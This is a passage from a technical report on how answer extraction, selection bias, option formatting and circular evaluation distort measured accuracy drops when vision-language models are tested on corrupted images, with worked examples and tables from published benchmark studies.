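### What if a damaged image changes the form of the reply?

An unparsed reply is one from which the scorer gets no valid letter. If clean and corrupted images had the same share of unparsed replies, both scores would be lower and the drop between them would be somewhat smaller. The problem is bigger if the share changes with the corruption.

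Liu and colleagues found that pattern matching failed on GPT-4v's replies when the model declined to answer, used different words from the options, or mentioned several letters. Corrupted images could make all three more common. For example, a model shown a badly blurred bus might write that the image is too unclear, describe "a large vehicle", or say that the answer could be A or C.

Corrupting an image could also make refusals less common. GPT-4v refused to answer in 1.8% of cases on MMBench, and about three quarters of those questions asked it to recognise a celebrity. If a blur hides the face, the model may no longer refuse.

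Nobody seems to have measured how the share of unparsed replies changes with severity. Saxena and colleagues don't report this share for any of their 133 settings. Their letter-only prompt probably keeps it low, but confirming that would require the counts.

The effect on the score depends on the fallback rule, which determines what the scorer does with unparsed replies. It can count them as wrong, assign a random option, or leave them out. Let $p$ be the accuracy on parsed replies, $u$ the share of unparsed replies, and $K$ the number of options. The first two rules give

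$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{wrong}} = p(1-u), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}} = p(1-u) + \frac{u}{K}$$

Suppose a model picks correctly on 70% of parsed replies, whether the images are clean or corrupted, but its unparsed replies rise from 2% to 12%. With four options, the scores are:

| Fallback rule | Clean images | Corrupted images | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 68.6% | 61.6% | 7.0 points |
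| Assign a random option | 69.1% | 64.6% | 4.5 points |
| Leave out | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

The model chooses equally well whenever the scorer can read its answer, so neither the 7.0 nor the 4.5 points reflect worse choices. Both are large for this kind of test. Saxena and colleagues' figures imply that each of their nine main models lost less than 4 points on MMBench, averaged over all 133 settings.

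Leaving out replies that give no answer can hide a loss in performance. Suppose the blur makes one question in ten unreadable and the model declines to answer only those. Its accuracy on the remaining replies could stay at 70% or even rise, although it answers fewer questions.

The random rule has a different weakness, which is that it ignores information that unparsed replies seem to contain. When GPT-4 read the MMBench replies that had failed pattern matching, roughly 66% were correct for Qwen-VL-Plus and 44% for GPT-4v, both well above the 25% that random assignment would give. These are rough estimates, because the match rates and accuracies may not cover exactly the same questions. A random rule can also hide a broken extractor. Karmakar and Chatterjee's 14.2% was suspicious because it was so far below chance, and random assignment would have raised it to a less conspicuous level.

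Published descriptions often leave the rule incomplete. Liu and colleagues ran their tests with VLMEvalKit, a toolkit that includes MMBench's scoring code. A reply that matches no option is marked Z, which never matches the key, so the reply counts as wrong. They say that GPT-4 returned a valid choice in almost all cases, but they don't say what the toolkit does in the rest. Khatun and Brown put replies without an answer in a separate category, "Bad Output", and report how common they were. This is more informative than applying any single fallback rule, because readers can work out the score under each rule.

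Separating two kinds of unparsed reply would also help. Some contain an answer that the program missed, which a better extractor can find. In others, the model wrote that it couldn't tell, so there is no answer to extract. Counting these as wrong makes sense when the model has to answer, but in many real uses an honest "too blurred to tell" is better than a confident mistake.

### Direct letters and reasoned replies

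Saxena and colleagues compared direct answers with reasoned ones on corrupted images, using two sizes of Qwen3-VL. In direct mode, the model gives only a letter. In step-by-step mode, the same model reasons first, then ends with a line containing "Answer:" and a letter. They also tested the "Thinking" versions of both sizes, which are separate models that always reason at length.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and the average drop over the 133 corrupted settings. For the direct mode, Saxena and colleagues report drops only as a share of what the image adds to a model's score, so the drops in the table were converted from those shares to points.

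| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | MMBench, mean drop | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| 4B, step by step | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| 4B, Thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| 8B, step by step | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| 8B, Thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

On MMMU-Pro, scores drop more with reasoning than without it at both model sizes. The gap is even larger in the worst cases, with the 8B model losing at most 9.0 points in direct mode while its Thinking version loses 23.1 under severe upsampling. On MMBench the differences are small, and the 4B Thinking model does about as well as the direct one.

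Reasoning may make a model more fragile, perhaps because an early misreading of the picture carries through to the answer, but the modes also differ in where the scorer finds the letter. A direct reply has it at the start, and a reasoned reply has it at the end. Replies are cut off at 2,048 tokens in the direct and step-by-step modes and at 8,192 for the Thinking models. If a damaged image makes a model reconsider its answer for longer, it may run out of tokens before it writes the letter. Qwen-2.5-7B's repetitions show that this can happen, although Karmakar and Chatterjee's limit was much lower.

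A rough calculation shows how many more replies would have to go unparsed to explain why accuracy drops more with step-by-step replies than with direct ones. It assumes that the scorer counts unparsed replies as wrong, that direct replies always parse, and that the unparsed replies would have been right as often as the rest. On MMBench, the step-by-step drops are 0.6 and 0.7 points larger than the direct ones, and a rise of less than one percentage point in unparsed replies would explain this. For the 8B model on MMMU-Pro, the difference is 2.6 points, so the share of unparsed replies would have to rise by about 6 percentage points on average. A rise that large is harder to believe, though possible for long answers to university-level questions.

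The Thinking models also have different weights from the direct models, and they pick tokens partly at random, whereas the direct models always take the most probable one. They score much higher on clean MMMU-Pro questions, so their scores can fall further. Saxena and colleagues left the Thinking models out of a question-by-question comparison because their output has a different format.

Karmakar and Chatterjee's repair could help distinguish, with fairly little extra computation, whether the larger drops come from reasoning or from answer extraction. A tester could add "Final answer:" to each stored reply and allow only an option letter to follow. If the larger drops remained, reasoning would be the likelier cause. If they shrank to the level of the direct mode, the scorer had probably been missing answers that the model was able to give.

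## Do the order and labels of the options change the score?

Even when the scorer reads a letter correctly, the model may have chosen it because of selection bias, which has two forms. Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as the first or last, and label bias is a preference for a symbol, such as the letter A, wherever it appears. Because A always comes first in an ordinary list, a model that picks A too often could have either bias.

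### Telling position from label

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied 20 text-only models. In one experiment they moved the correct answer to the same slot in every MMLU exam question. Two of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Original order | Key always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
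| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA-30B beats GPT-3.5-Turbo when every key is A and trails it by about 20 points when every key is D.

To find out whether the slot or the letter caused the bias, Zheng and colleagues measured the model's recall for each letter. Recall for A is the share of questions whose correct answer is A that the model gets right. An unbiased model has about the same recall for every letter, so the standard deviation of the recalls measures the bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points.

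They then shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter appeared in every slot about equally often, so position bias averaged out and only label bias remained. The spread barely changed, at 5.1. When they instead removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, only position bias remained, and the spread fell to 1.0. For this model, the bias came mostly from the labels.

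This doesn't hold for all 20 models. Without letters, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, and the bias of two Llama 2 models grew slightly on MMLU. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues also had to change the scoring method when they removed the letters. They compared the probabilities of the letters when the options had them and the probabilities of whole answers when they didn't, so a difference in bias may not be due to the labels alone.

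A Qwen vision-language model in *When the Judge Acts* (2026) shows the opposite pattern, position bias. It had to pick the best of several images. When two-character codes unrelated to order replaced the letters, it still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, against 27.8% expected by chance. Testers therefore can't assume that one kind of bias explains every model.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the correct answer between slots with newer text-only models. When the models answered directly, without worked examples, the gap between the best and worst slot was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 12.1 for Qwen3-235B. Asking the models to think step by step cut the gap to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.7 for Qwen3-235B, but didn't change it for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have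 less bias, but their direct-answer figures support this only weakly, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B had a gap of 6.6 points, about half that of Qwen3-235B. The direct-answer figures are more relevant here because corruption tests such as Saxena and colleagues' mostly ask for a bare letter.

### How PriDe removes the bias

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the option beside it:

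$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, I) = \frac{1}{Z}\;P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\;P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q)$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th letter, $q$ the question, $I$ the order of the options, and $o_{I(i)}$ the option labeled $d_i$ in that order. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. PriDe also assumes that neither the prior nor the belief about the content depends on the order.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the two. A tester shows a model a badly blurred image of a bus and asks the question four times, rotating the options so that "bus" appears beside each letter once.

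| Letter beside "bus" | Probability of A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| B | 36.8% | 30.1% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| C | 36.8% | 16.5% | 30.1% | 16.5% |
| D | 36.8% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 30.1% |

The model's most probable letter is A in all four orders, so it is right only once. But each letter has had each option beside it exactly once. If one averages the logarithms down a column, the content contributes the same amount to every column, and any remaining difference between letters is the prior:

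$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, I)\Big)$$

The softmax turns the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, and $n$ is the number of orders. In the example, the prior is 42.6% for A and 19.1% for each of the others. Dividing the second row by the prior gives 1.57 for B and 0.86 for A, C and D, so the corrected answer is B, the bus. The corrected answer is also the bus in the other rows.

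Rotating every question would take four times as many model runs. PriDe rotates only a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, averages their priors, and divides the letter probabilities for all other questions by this average. It doesn't need the answer key. It removes position and label bias together, because the two can't be separated in a normal list.

The method needs the letter probabilities, which aren't available for some commercial models. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 100 sampled answers per prompt. A prior from one subject area worked reasonably well in another, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different. A prior estimated on four-option questions can't be used for the two- and three-option questions in MMBench.

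When PriDe changed a model's answer, the model's confidence in its original answer had usually been low. This finding is directly relevant to damaged images.

### Brackets, commas and numerals

Like the order of the options, their formatting should not affect the score. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) varied three details of the prompt: the option symbols (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around each symbol (four styles, such as "A." and "(A)"), and the separator between options (a line break, comma or semicolon). These combine into 48 formats with the same meaning. They tested seven multimodal models on five question sets, and rotated the options to control for order effects.

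On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, a change of format moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-last place to first, with a gain of nearly 50 points. Such leaps are confined to some models and sets. Results on V\*Bench, which asks about small details in large images, are more typical of newer models:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 81.7% |
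| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 71.8% |

Even the smallest of these ranges, 2.7 points, is about as large as the average accuracy drop of Saxena and colleagues' models on MMBench. In 7 of the 48 formats, the 7B Qwen model outscored the 32B one.

The shifts are partly caused by the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model reads it. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the list of options never contains the plain token "A" that the model has to reply with. Formats split this way lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 43 points on average and Qwen2-VL's by 18, but had no bad effect on Qwen2.5-VL or Phi-4. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate, and its scores varied least. The scorer accepted only the bare symbol, so a reply of "A)" counted as wrong, but Rosenthal and colleagues report that failures to follow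 the instruction don't explain the shifts.

The choice of symbols also affects accuracy. On V\*Bench, accuracy averaged about 80% with letters, 75% with numerals and 74% with Roman numerals. Familiarity can't fully explain this, because the names of Greek letters, which few exams use as labels, did slightly better than numerals. Rosenthal and colleagues link the differences to how sharply certain parts of the model focus on one symbol when copying it into the reply. This sharpness correlates strongly with accuracy (0.93), but the correlation is based on only four or five sets of symbols.

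A robustness test normally uses the same option format for clean and corrupted images, so a model that handles brackets badly loses answers in both runs. As with string matching, these lost answers still make the drop in score look smaller. MMMU-Pro uses the "(A)" style. Papers should report the format alongside their results, as Rosenthal and colleagues recommend.

### Harder questions bring out the bias

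The best evidence on how the bias varies in vision-language models comes from Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*. They wrote 63,894 questions about birds, dogs, aircraft, cars, food and wild species, in which the model chooses which of four descriptions fits a photograph.

Every photograph comes with an easy, a medium and a hard list of answer options. For a yellow-headed blackbird, the easy distractors describe things such as vehicles or food, the medium ones other birds, and the hard ones very similar blackbirds. The level depends on how similar the descriptions are, as computed by a separate text model. The correct answers are spread evenly over A to D.

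Atabuzzaman and colleagues ran each test with the labels in the order ABCD and again in the order DCBA. A model that picks the label A in both runs has a label bias, and one that picks the first option in both (A, then D) has a position bias.

On easy questions, the models chose the four letters about equally often. On hard ones, LLaVA-v1.5-13B showed label bias, choosing A nearly three times as often as it should have, wherever A appeared among the options. InternVL2.5-8B leaned only slightly towards A. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed a mixture of label and position bias. It favoured D when D came first, but for the normal order the paper gives the favoured letter as A in a figure caption and C in the text.

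The accuracies below are for the bird questions without species names, with the labels in normal and then reversed order.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0 / 100.0% | 99.4 / 99.0% | 64.9 / 63.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 100.0 / 100.0% | 98.7 / 99.1% | 62.2 / 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0 / 92.6% | 99.1 / 88.6% | 61.8 / 46.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 100.0 / 94.7% | 91.8 / 82.8% | 37.5 / 34.7% |

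The drop in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from reversing the labels grows from 7 points to 15 as the questions get harder. LLaVA's scores with the two label orders differ by less than 3 points on the hard questions, even though its bias is strongest there. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four labels, a model that picks A too often gains on the quarter of questions where A is correct and loses on the rest, whichever order is used. Similar scores in both orders therefore don't show that a model is unbiased.

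The two stronger models do better in this table, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to be less biased, though not immune. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), however, found that most of the models it tested favoured options A and C and avoided the last one, and that this preference was more consistent, not weaker, in the stronger models.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also offer a correction that works on logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. They average the model's letter probabilities over questions without meaningful content, and again over a random 10% of the real questions. Each average is shifted so that its mean is zero, and the mean of the two is the bias vector $B$. The corrected logits are

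$$L' = L - \frac{\alpha}{1 + \exp(c - \tau)}\,B, \qquad c = \max(L) - \operatorname{mean}(L)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 2$. The quantity $c$ measures confidence, so the correction is strongest when the model is unsure. It is gentler than PriDe because $B$ contains probabilities while logits are on a logarithmic scale. With the priors from the bus example, it would remove at most about a quarter of the bias.

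It still helped LLaVA, the weaker model, considerably. LLaVA's accuracy on medium dog questions rose from 45.0% to 66.3%, and most of its other gains were between 1 and 10 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.8.

### What is left when the image is gone

Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Blind Guessing*, tested three video models, now dated, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about short and long clips. In separate runs, they replaced every frame with black, deleted the question, or emptied the answer options. Each change makes it impossible to work out the correct answer, so an unbiased model should choose each option equally often.

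Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA strongly preferred the second option and largely ignored those towards the end of the list. The third model, SeViLA, spread its choices close to evenly across the options on one set. The program picks the first option whenever the probabilities are tied, so some of SeViLA's choices of that option came from the code rather than the model.

Their correction, BOLD, uses these impossible tasks to estimate the prior. It combines the model's option probabilities from the three kinds of run, then divides the normal probabilities by this estimate, as PriDe does. The version with tuned weights raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy on one set from about 35% to 37.5% but hardly changed SeViLA's.

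### Why corruption should strengthen the bias

A small model brings these findings together. The numbers are an illustration, not a fit to any data. Let the probability of choosing option $k$ be

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(s\,e_k + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s\,e_j + b_j)}$$

where $e_k$ is the evidence for the option in the clean image, $b_k$ the bias towards its slot and letter, and $s$ the share of the evidence that survives the corruption. This is PriDe's assumption with a dial for the image added. Corruption turns down $s$ and leaves $b_k$ alone, so the bias has less to compete with.

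Take four options, with evidence of 3 for the key and 0 for the others, and a bias of 0.8 towards A.

| Evidence left ($s$) | Correct if the key is A | Correct if the key is B | Share of A answers, keys evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 83% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 51% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 30% | 42% |
| 0 | 43% | 19% | 43% |

On the clean image, accuracy is 11 points higher when the key is A than when it is B. At $s = 0.2$, the setting used in the bus example, the gap is 27 points. Between these two levels, accuracy falls by 36 points if the key is A and by 52 if it is B, although the image loses the same amount of evidence in both cases.

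When the keys are spread evenly across the letters, these differences largely cancel. Overall accuracy falls from 85% to 37%, compared with 87% to 38% for a model without the bias. This assumes that the model samples its answers according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most probable letter, as the direct-answer models in VLM-RobustBench do, the bias can reduce accuracy far more. Once $s$ is below 0.27, such a model gets every question in this example wrong unless the key is A, even though the image still provides evidence for the right option.

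The hard questions of Atabuzzaman and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They leave the image intact but bring the options closer together, which shrinks the difference in evidence between the key and the other options. It is a reasonable guess that blur or noise has the same effect. A corruption could also change $b_k$ itself, for example if the model treats a very dark image as a cue for a particular answer, but the illustration does not include this.

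### Uneven keys

The position of the correct answers affects the score most when the model can't make out the image at all. If a model always answers A on such images, and A is correct for 40% of the questions, it scores 40%, whereas random guessing among four options would average 25%. Another model that always answers D, on a test where D is correct for 15% of the questions, scores 15%. If both models score 85% on clean images, their accuracy falls by 45 and 70 points respectively, even though neither can make out anything in the corrupted images.

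In some answer keys, the correct answer falls under certain letters more often than others. Loginova and colleagues found this in the released test questions of Video-MME, a widely used video benchmark, and had to balance the key before measuring bias. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), language models also produce uneven keys when they write whole questions, as do vision-language models when they write questions about images.

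Shuffling the options once, before any testing, mostly removes the imbalance in how often each letter is correct. In a random sample of 869 four-option questions, the share of correct answers under any one letter would rarely be more than 3 percentage points away from 25%. Asking every question in each rotation of its options removes the imbalance completely, but takes several times as many queries.

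### Has anyone measured the bias on corrupted images?

No published study seems to have measured position or label bias on the same questions with clean and corrupted images. Two come close.

*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the distortion in an image and reports how often they choose each answer slot. Most models spread their answers fairly evenly, but Qwen2-VL-7B had an extreme preference for C and D. There is no clean run for comparison, so these results don't show whether distortion affected that preference. The distortion also doesn't remove the evidence needed to answer, since a stronger blur may be easier to name.

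*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) did use blurred images, but it studied a preference for longer options rather than for a position or letter. On bird questions without species names, GPT-4o scored 71% when all options were long, 45% when only the correct one was short, and 93% when only the correct one was long. Some of this difference is legitimate, because a longer description gives the model more features to check. Across the paper's experiments, the preference for long options grew when the images were blurred, as the illustration predicts for any bias that doesn't depend on the image.

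For position and label bias, the link to corruption therefore rests on the difficulty result, the blacked-out videos and the model above. To test it, anyone who has kept the letters from a robustness test can count how often each was chosen at every severity, and compute recall separately for correct answers under A, B, C and D, without running the model again. A rising share of A answers would show that the bias has more influence, but not that the bias itself has grown, since in the illustration the share rises from 30% to 42% while $b_k$ stays the same. To check whether the bias has grown, a tester could estimate PriDe's prior again on the corrupted images. For a sample of 869 four-option questions, rotating the options in 5% of them would take about 130 extra replies per setting.

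## What does circular evaluation correct, and what does it add?

Circular evaluation asks a question once for every rotation of its options and gives credit only if the model picks the right answer every time. Liu and colleagues introduced it with MMBench because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and because the models they tested favoured certain letters. The method stops guessing and letter preference from inflating a model's score. It also makes many accuracy drops look larger, and only part of that increase is a correction.

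### The procedure

A question with $K$ options goes through up to $K$ passes:

1. The program asks the question with the options in their original order and extracts a letter.
2. If the letter is wrong, the question counts as wrong and the program goes on to the next question. This is early stopping.
3. If the letter is right, the program moves the first option to the end of the list and letters the options afresh, so that the key gets a different letter. It then asks again.
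4. The question counts as correct once the model has picked the key in all $K$ orders.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the apple question. All four prompts begin "How many apples are there in the image?" and continue as follows:

| Pass | Options in the prompt | Key | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. 4; B. 3; C. 2; D. 1 | A | A, right |
| 2 | A. 3; B. 2; C. 1; D. 4 | D | D, right |
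| 3 | A. 2; B. 1; C. 4; D. 3 | C | B, wrong |
| 4 | A. 1; B. 4; C. 3; D. 2 | B | B, right |

(The published example has "D. 5" in the third list, apparently by mistake.) The model picks the correct answer in three of four passes but gets no credit. With early stopping, the program would not run the fourth pass.

If each pass is right with independent probability $p$, the expected number of passes is

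$$\frac{1-p^K}{1-p}$$

With four options, early stopping takes an average of 3.4 passes at $p = 0.9$ and 1.3 at $p = 0.25$, so it saves the most on weak models and badly corrupted images. But stopping after the first mistake means the model's choices in the remaining orders are never recorded. The tester then can't compute the average accuracy over rotations or count how often the model picks each slot.

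Without early stopping, rotating the options of every question in VLM-RobustBench would take roughly six times as many replies as asking each question once, mainly because MMMU-Pro questions have ten options each. Early stopping would reduce that number considerably, since the models get fewer than half of the MMMU-Pro questions right even on clean images.

### How far did scores fall?

Liu and colleagues scored 21 models both ways on MMBench's development questions. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

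| Model | Single-pass accuracy | Circular accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4v | 85.1% | 74.3% | 10.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7% | 62.5% | 11.2 |
| VisualGLM-6B | 63.1% | 36.1% | 27.0 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | 34.1 |

InternLM-XComposer2 trails GPT-4v slightly when each question is asked once, but leads it by almost 5 points under circular evaluation. The gap between the two LLaVA models grows from 2.1 to 4.7 points. Liu and colleagues consider wider gaps an advantage because they make models easier to tell apart.

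*CHOICE* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on questions about satellite and aerial images, using circular evaluation on 19 open models, including four specialised in such images. The table gives single-pass and then circular accuracy for three groups of tasks: describing a whole image, comparing objects or dates, and common-sense reasoning.

| Model | Whole image | Comparison | Common sense |
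|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 85.5 / 80.9% | 74.2 / 63.6% | 91.4 / 86.7% |
| InternVL2-40B | 83.8 / 77.6% | 72.1 / 57.7% | 94.6 / 92.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68.6 / 58.3% | 57.4 / 34.9% | 74.9 / 63.4% |
| LHRS-Bot-nova | 68.8 / 47.8% | 52.6 / 24.0% | 64.4 / 34.1% |

On whole images, LLaVA-1.6-7B and LHRS-Bot-nova (one of the specialised models) have nearly the same single-pass accuracy, but their scores differ by more than 10 points under circular evaluation. LHRS-Bot-nova's right answers evidently depend much more on the order of the options.

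These models are also old, and current ones may well lose less under circular evaluation. Published pairs of single-pass and circular scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

### What does a guessing model score?

A model that knows nothing about the picture can score very differently under circular evaluation, depending on how it guesses.

Suppose that it guesses at random and independently on every pass. Each pass succeeds with probability $1/K$, and the model needs $K$ successes in a row, so it passes the question with probability

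$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{K}$$

| Options | Chance of passing, asked once | Chance of passing, circular |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10% | one in 10 billion |

Under circular evaluation, random guessing almost never gets a four-option question right, but it still gets a quarter of two-option questions right. MMBench contains questions with two, three and four options, so the score expected from random guessing depends on the proportion of each.

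Now suppose the model always picks the same slot, such as the first. The key is in that slot in exactly one of the $K$ rotations. The model gets that pass right and all others wrong, so it scores 0. A model that always answers A also scores 0.

LHRS-Bot, one of the specialised models that An and colleagues tested, comes close to this pattern. In single-pass scoring, it scored 25.2% on counting, 26.7% on the relative position of two objects and 26.0% on seasons, all near the 25% expected from guessing. Under circular evaluation, it passed none of these 1,000 questions. A model guessing independently each time would pass about four on average and have only a 2% chance of passing none, so LHRS-Bot more likely had a fixed preference for a slot or letter.

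A model can also guess by content. When asked how many apples there are, it might choose "4" wherever that option appears in the list, because four is a common answer. If four is correct, the model passes every rotation. If its single-pass score without the image is $b$ and comes entirely from such consistent guesses, its circular score without the image is also $b$.

When An and colleagues asked LHRS-Bot whether two vehicles had the same colour, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Can't judge", it answered "No" regardless of the order of the options. They gave it no score on this task. Under circular evaluation, it would have passed every question whose correct answer was "No" without comparing the vehicles.

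Rotating the options doesn't remove language priors, the expectations that a model gets from the text alone. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored only 2.9% on MMBench without images under circular evaluation, but this is probably due more to how they filtered the questions than to the rotations. They had already used GPT-4 and other text-only models to find questions that could be answered without the image, and had removed those that failed a manual check.

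To measure how much of a circular score comes from the text, a tester has to repeat the circular evaluation without the images. Comparing a circular score obtained with images to a single-pass score obtained without them would understate how much the images help.

### What happens to an accuracy drop?

Take a test with four options per question. The model knows the answer to 80% of the questions on clean images and to 40% on corrupted ones, and it guesses the rest. The corruption has therefore cost it 40 points of knowledge. A quarter of the guesses are right when each question is asked once, so single-pass accuracy is

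$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 85.0\%, \qquad 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 55.0\%$$

The measured drop is only 30 points because the model guesses more often on corrupted images, and lucky guesses hide part of the loss. Circular accuracy depends on how the model guesses:

| How the model guesses | Single-pass, clean and corrupted | Circular, clean and corrupted | Circular drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random on each pass | 85.0% and 55.0% | 80.1% and 40.2% | about 40 points |
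| Always the same slot | 85.0% and 55.0% | 80.0% and 40.0% | 40 points |
| Consistently by content, right for a quarter | 85.0% and 55.0% | 85.0% and 55.0% | 30 points |

When a model guesses at random or by answer slot, circular evaluation recovers the true loss almost exactly. Subtracting the expected number of lucky guesses from the single-pass scores would also recover it, without extra passes. Neither method helps if the model guesses by content and the tester doesn't know how often such guesses are right.

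Now take a model that never guesses but sometimes slips, so that each pass is right with independent probability $p$. It passes a four-option question with probability $p^4$. If the corruption lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.90, then

$$0.95^4 = 81.5\%, \qquad 0.90^4 = 65.6\%$$

Circular evaluation turns a 5-point drop into one of about 16 points, even though no lucky guesses were hiding a loss. The circular score is lower because it measures how often the model answers a question correctly all four times.

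The rule can magnify or shrink a drop, depending on the model's starting $p$. The slope of $p^4$ is $4p^3$, which is above 3 near $p = 0.92$ but below 1 when $p$ is less than about 0.63. If a corruption lowers $p$ from 0.50 to 0.40, the circular score falls from 6.3% to 2.6%, so a 10-point drop becomes a drop of less than 4 points. With ten options, the scores would be so close to zero that almost no drop would remain. A strong model can therefore appear more fragile than a weak one simply because it starts with a higher score.

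Unreadable replies have the same effect. For example, a model might always choose correctly but have 2% of its replies go unparsed on clean images and 12% on corrupted ones. If the scorer counts these replies as wrong, single-pass accuracy falls from 98% to 88%. If they also occur independently across passes, circular accuracy falls from 92% to 60%.

Under circular evaluation, a model gets no credit for a question if it refuses to answer in one pass, even if it answers correctly in the others. This had a small effect on MMBench, where Gemini Pro Vision refused in 1.6% of all passes. Liu and colleagues estimate that its circular score would have been up to 2.4 points higher if it had answered those questions perfectly.

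### When are the passes not independent?

The $p^4$ calculation assumes that success in each pass is independent of success in the others. In practice, some questions are easy or hard whatever the order of the options. Suppose that a model gets 90% of the questions right in all four rotations and the rest wrong in all four. Its single-pass and circular accuracy are both 90%, whereas $p^4$ gives a circular accuracy of 65.6%.

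The direct-answer models of Saxena and colleagues don't sample, so they would normally give the same reply to a repeated prompt. Any variation between passes then comes from the order of the options, and a model unaffected by the order will be right on every pass or wrong on every pass.

An and colleagues report results for InternVL2-40B by task, so the assumption can be checked on each one. All the tasks below have four options.

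| Task | Single-pass accuracy | Predicted circular accuracy, $p^4$ | Actual circular accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of disaster | 95% | 81% | 93% |
| Location of an object | 77% | 35% | 67% |
| Number of objects | 53% | 8% | 41% |
| Relative position of two objects | 50% | 6% | 30% |
| Level of carbon dioxide emissions | 56% | 10% | 11% |

On four of the five tasks, the model does far better under circular evaluation than it would if its passes were independent. In the fifth, the model must say whether an area's emissions are very low, low, medium or high. The aerial photograph gives only indirect clues to emissions, and the model's choice seems to depend heavily on the order of the options. The model's single-pass accuracy is higher on this task than on the counting task, but under circular evaluation it passes only about a quarter as many questions as it does on the counting task.

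A strong position bias can push the circular score below $p^4$, because a model that favours one answer position tends to be right in one rotation and wrong in the others. The same emissions questions show this for the smaller InternVL2-8B, which scored 40% when asked once. If its four answers to each question were independent, it would have passed 2.6% of the questions. It passed only 1%, though the difference is only about three questions out of 200.

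Without assuming independence, one can only give limits. Let $\bar{p}$ be the accuracy averaged over all $K$ rotations, and $C$ the circular accuracy. Then

$$1 - K(1-\bar{p}) \;\le\; C \;\le\; \bar{p}$$

$C$ is lowest when every wrong answer falls on a different question, and highest when the wrong answers all fall on the same questions. For a drop from 95% to 90% with four options, $C$ lies between 80% and 95% on clean images and between 60% and 90% on corrupted ones. The 5-point drop could therefore appear as a 35-point drop in $C$. In principle, it could also appear as a 10-point rise, if the mistakes were scattered on clean images and concentrated on corrupted ones.

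A rise seems unlikely in practice, because corruption should strengthen selection bias by weakening the evidence that counteracts it. Blur might turn questions that the model answers correctly in any order into questions like those about emissions. Circular scores would then fall faster than single-pass scores, but testing this requires both scores on the same corrupted images.

### Does it correct selection bias?

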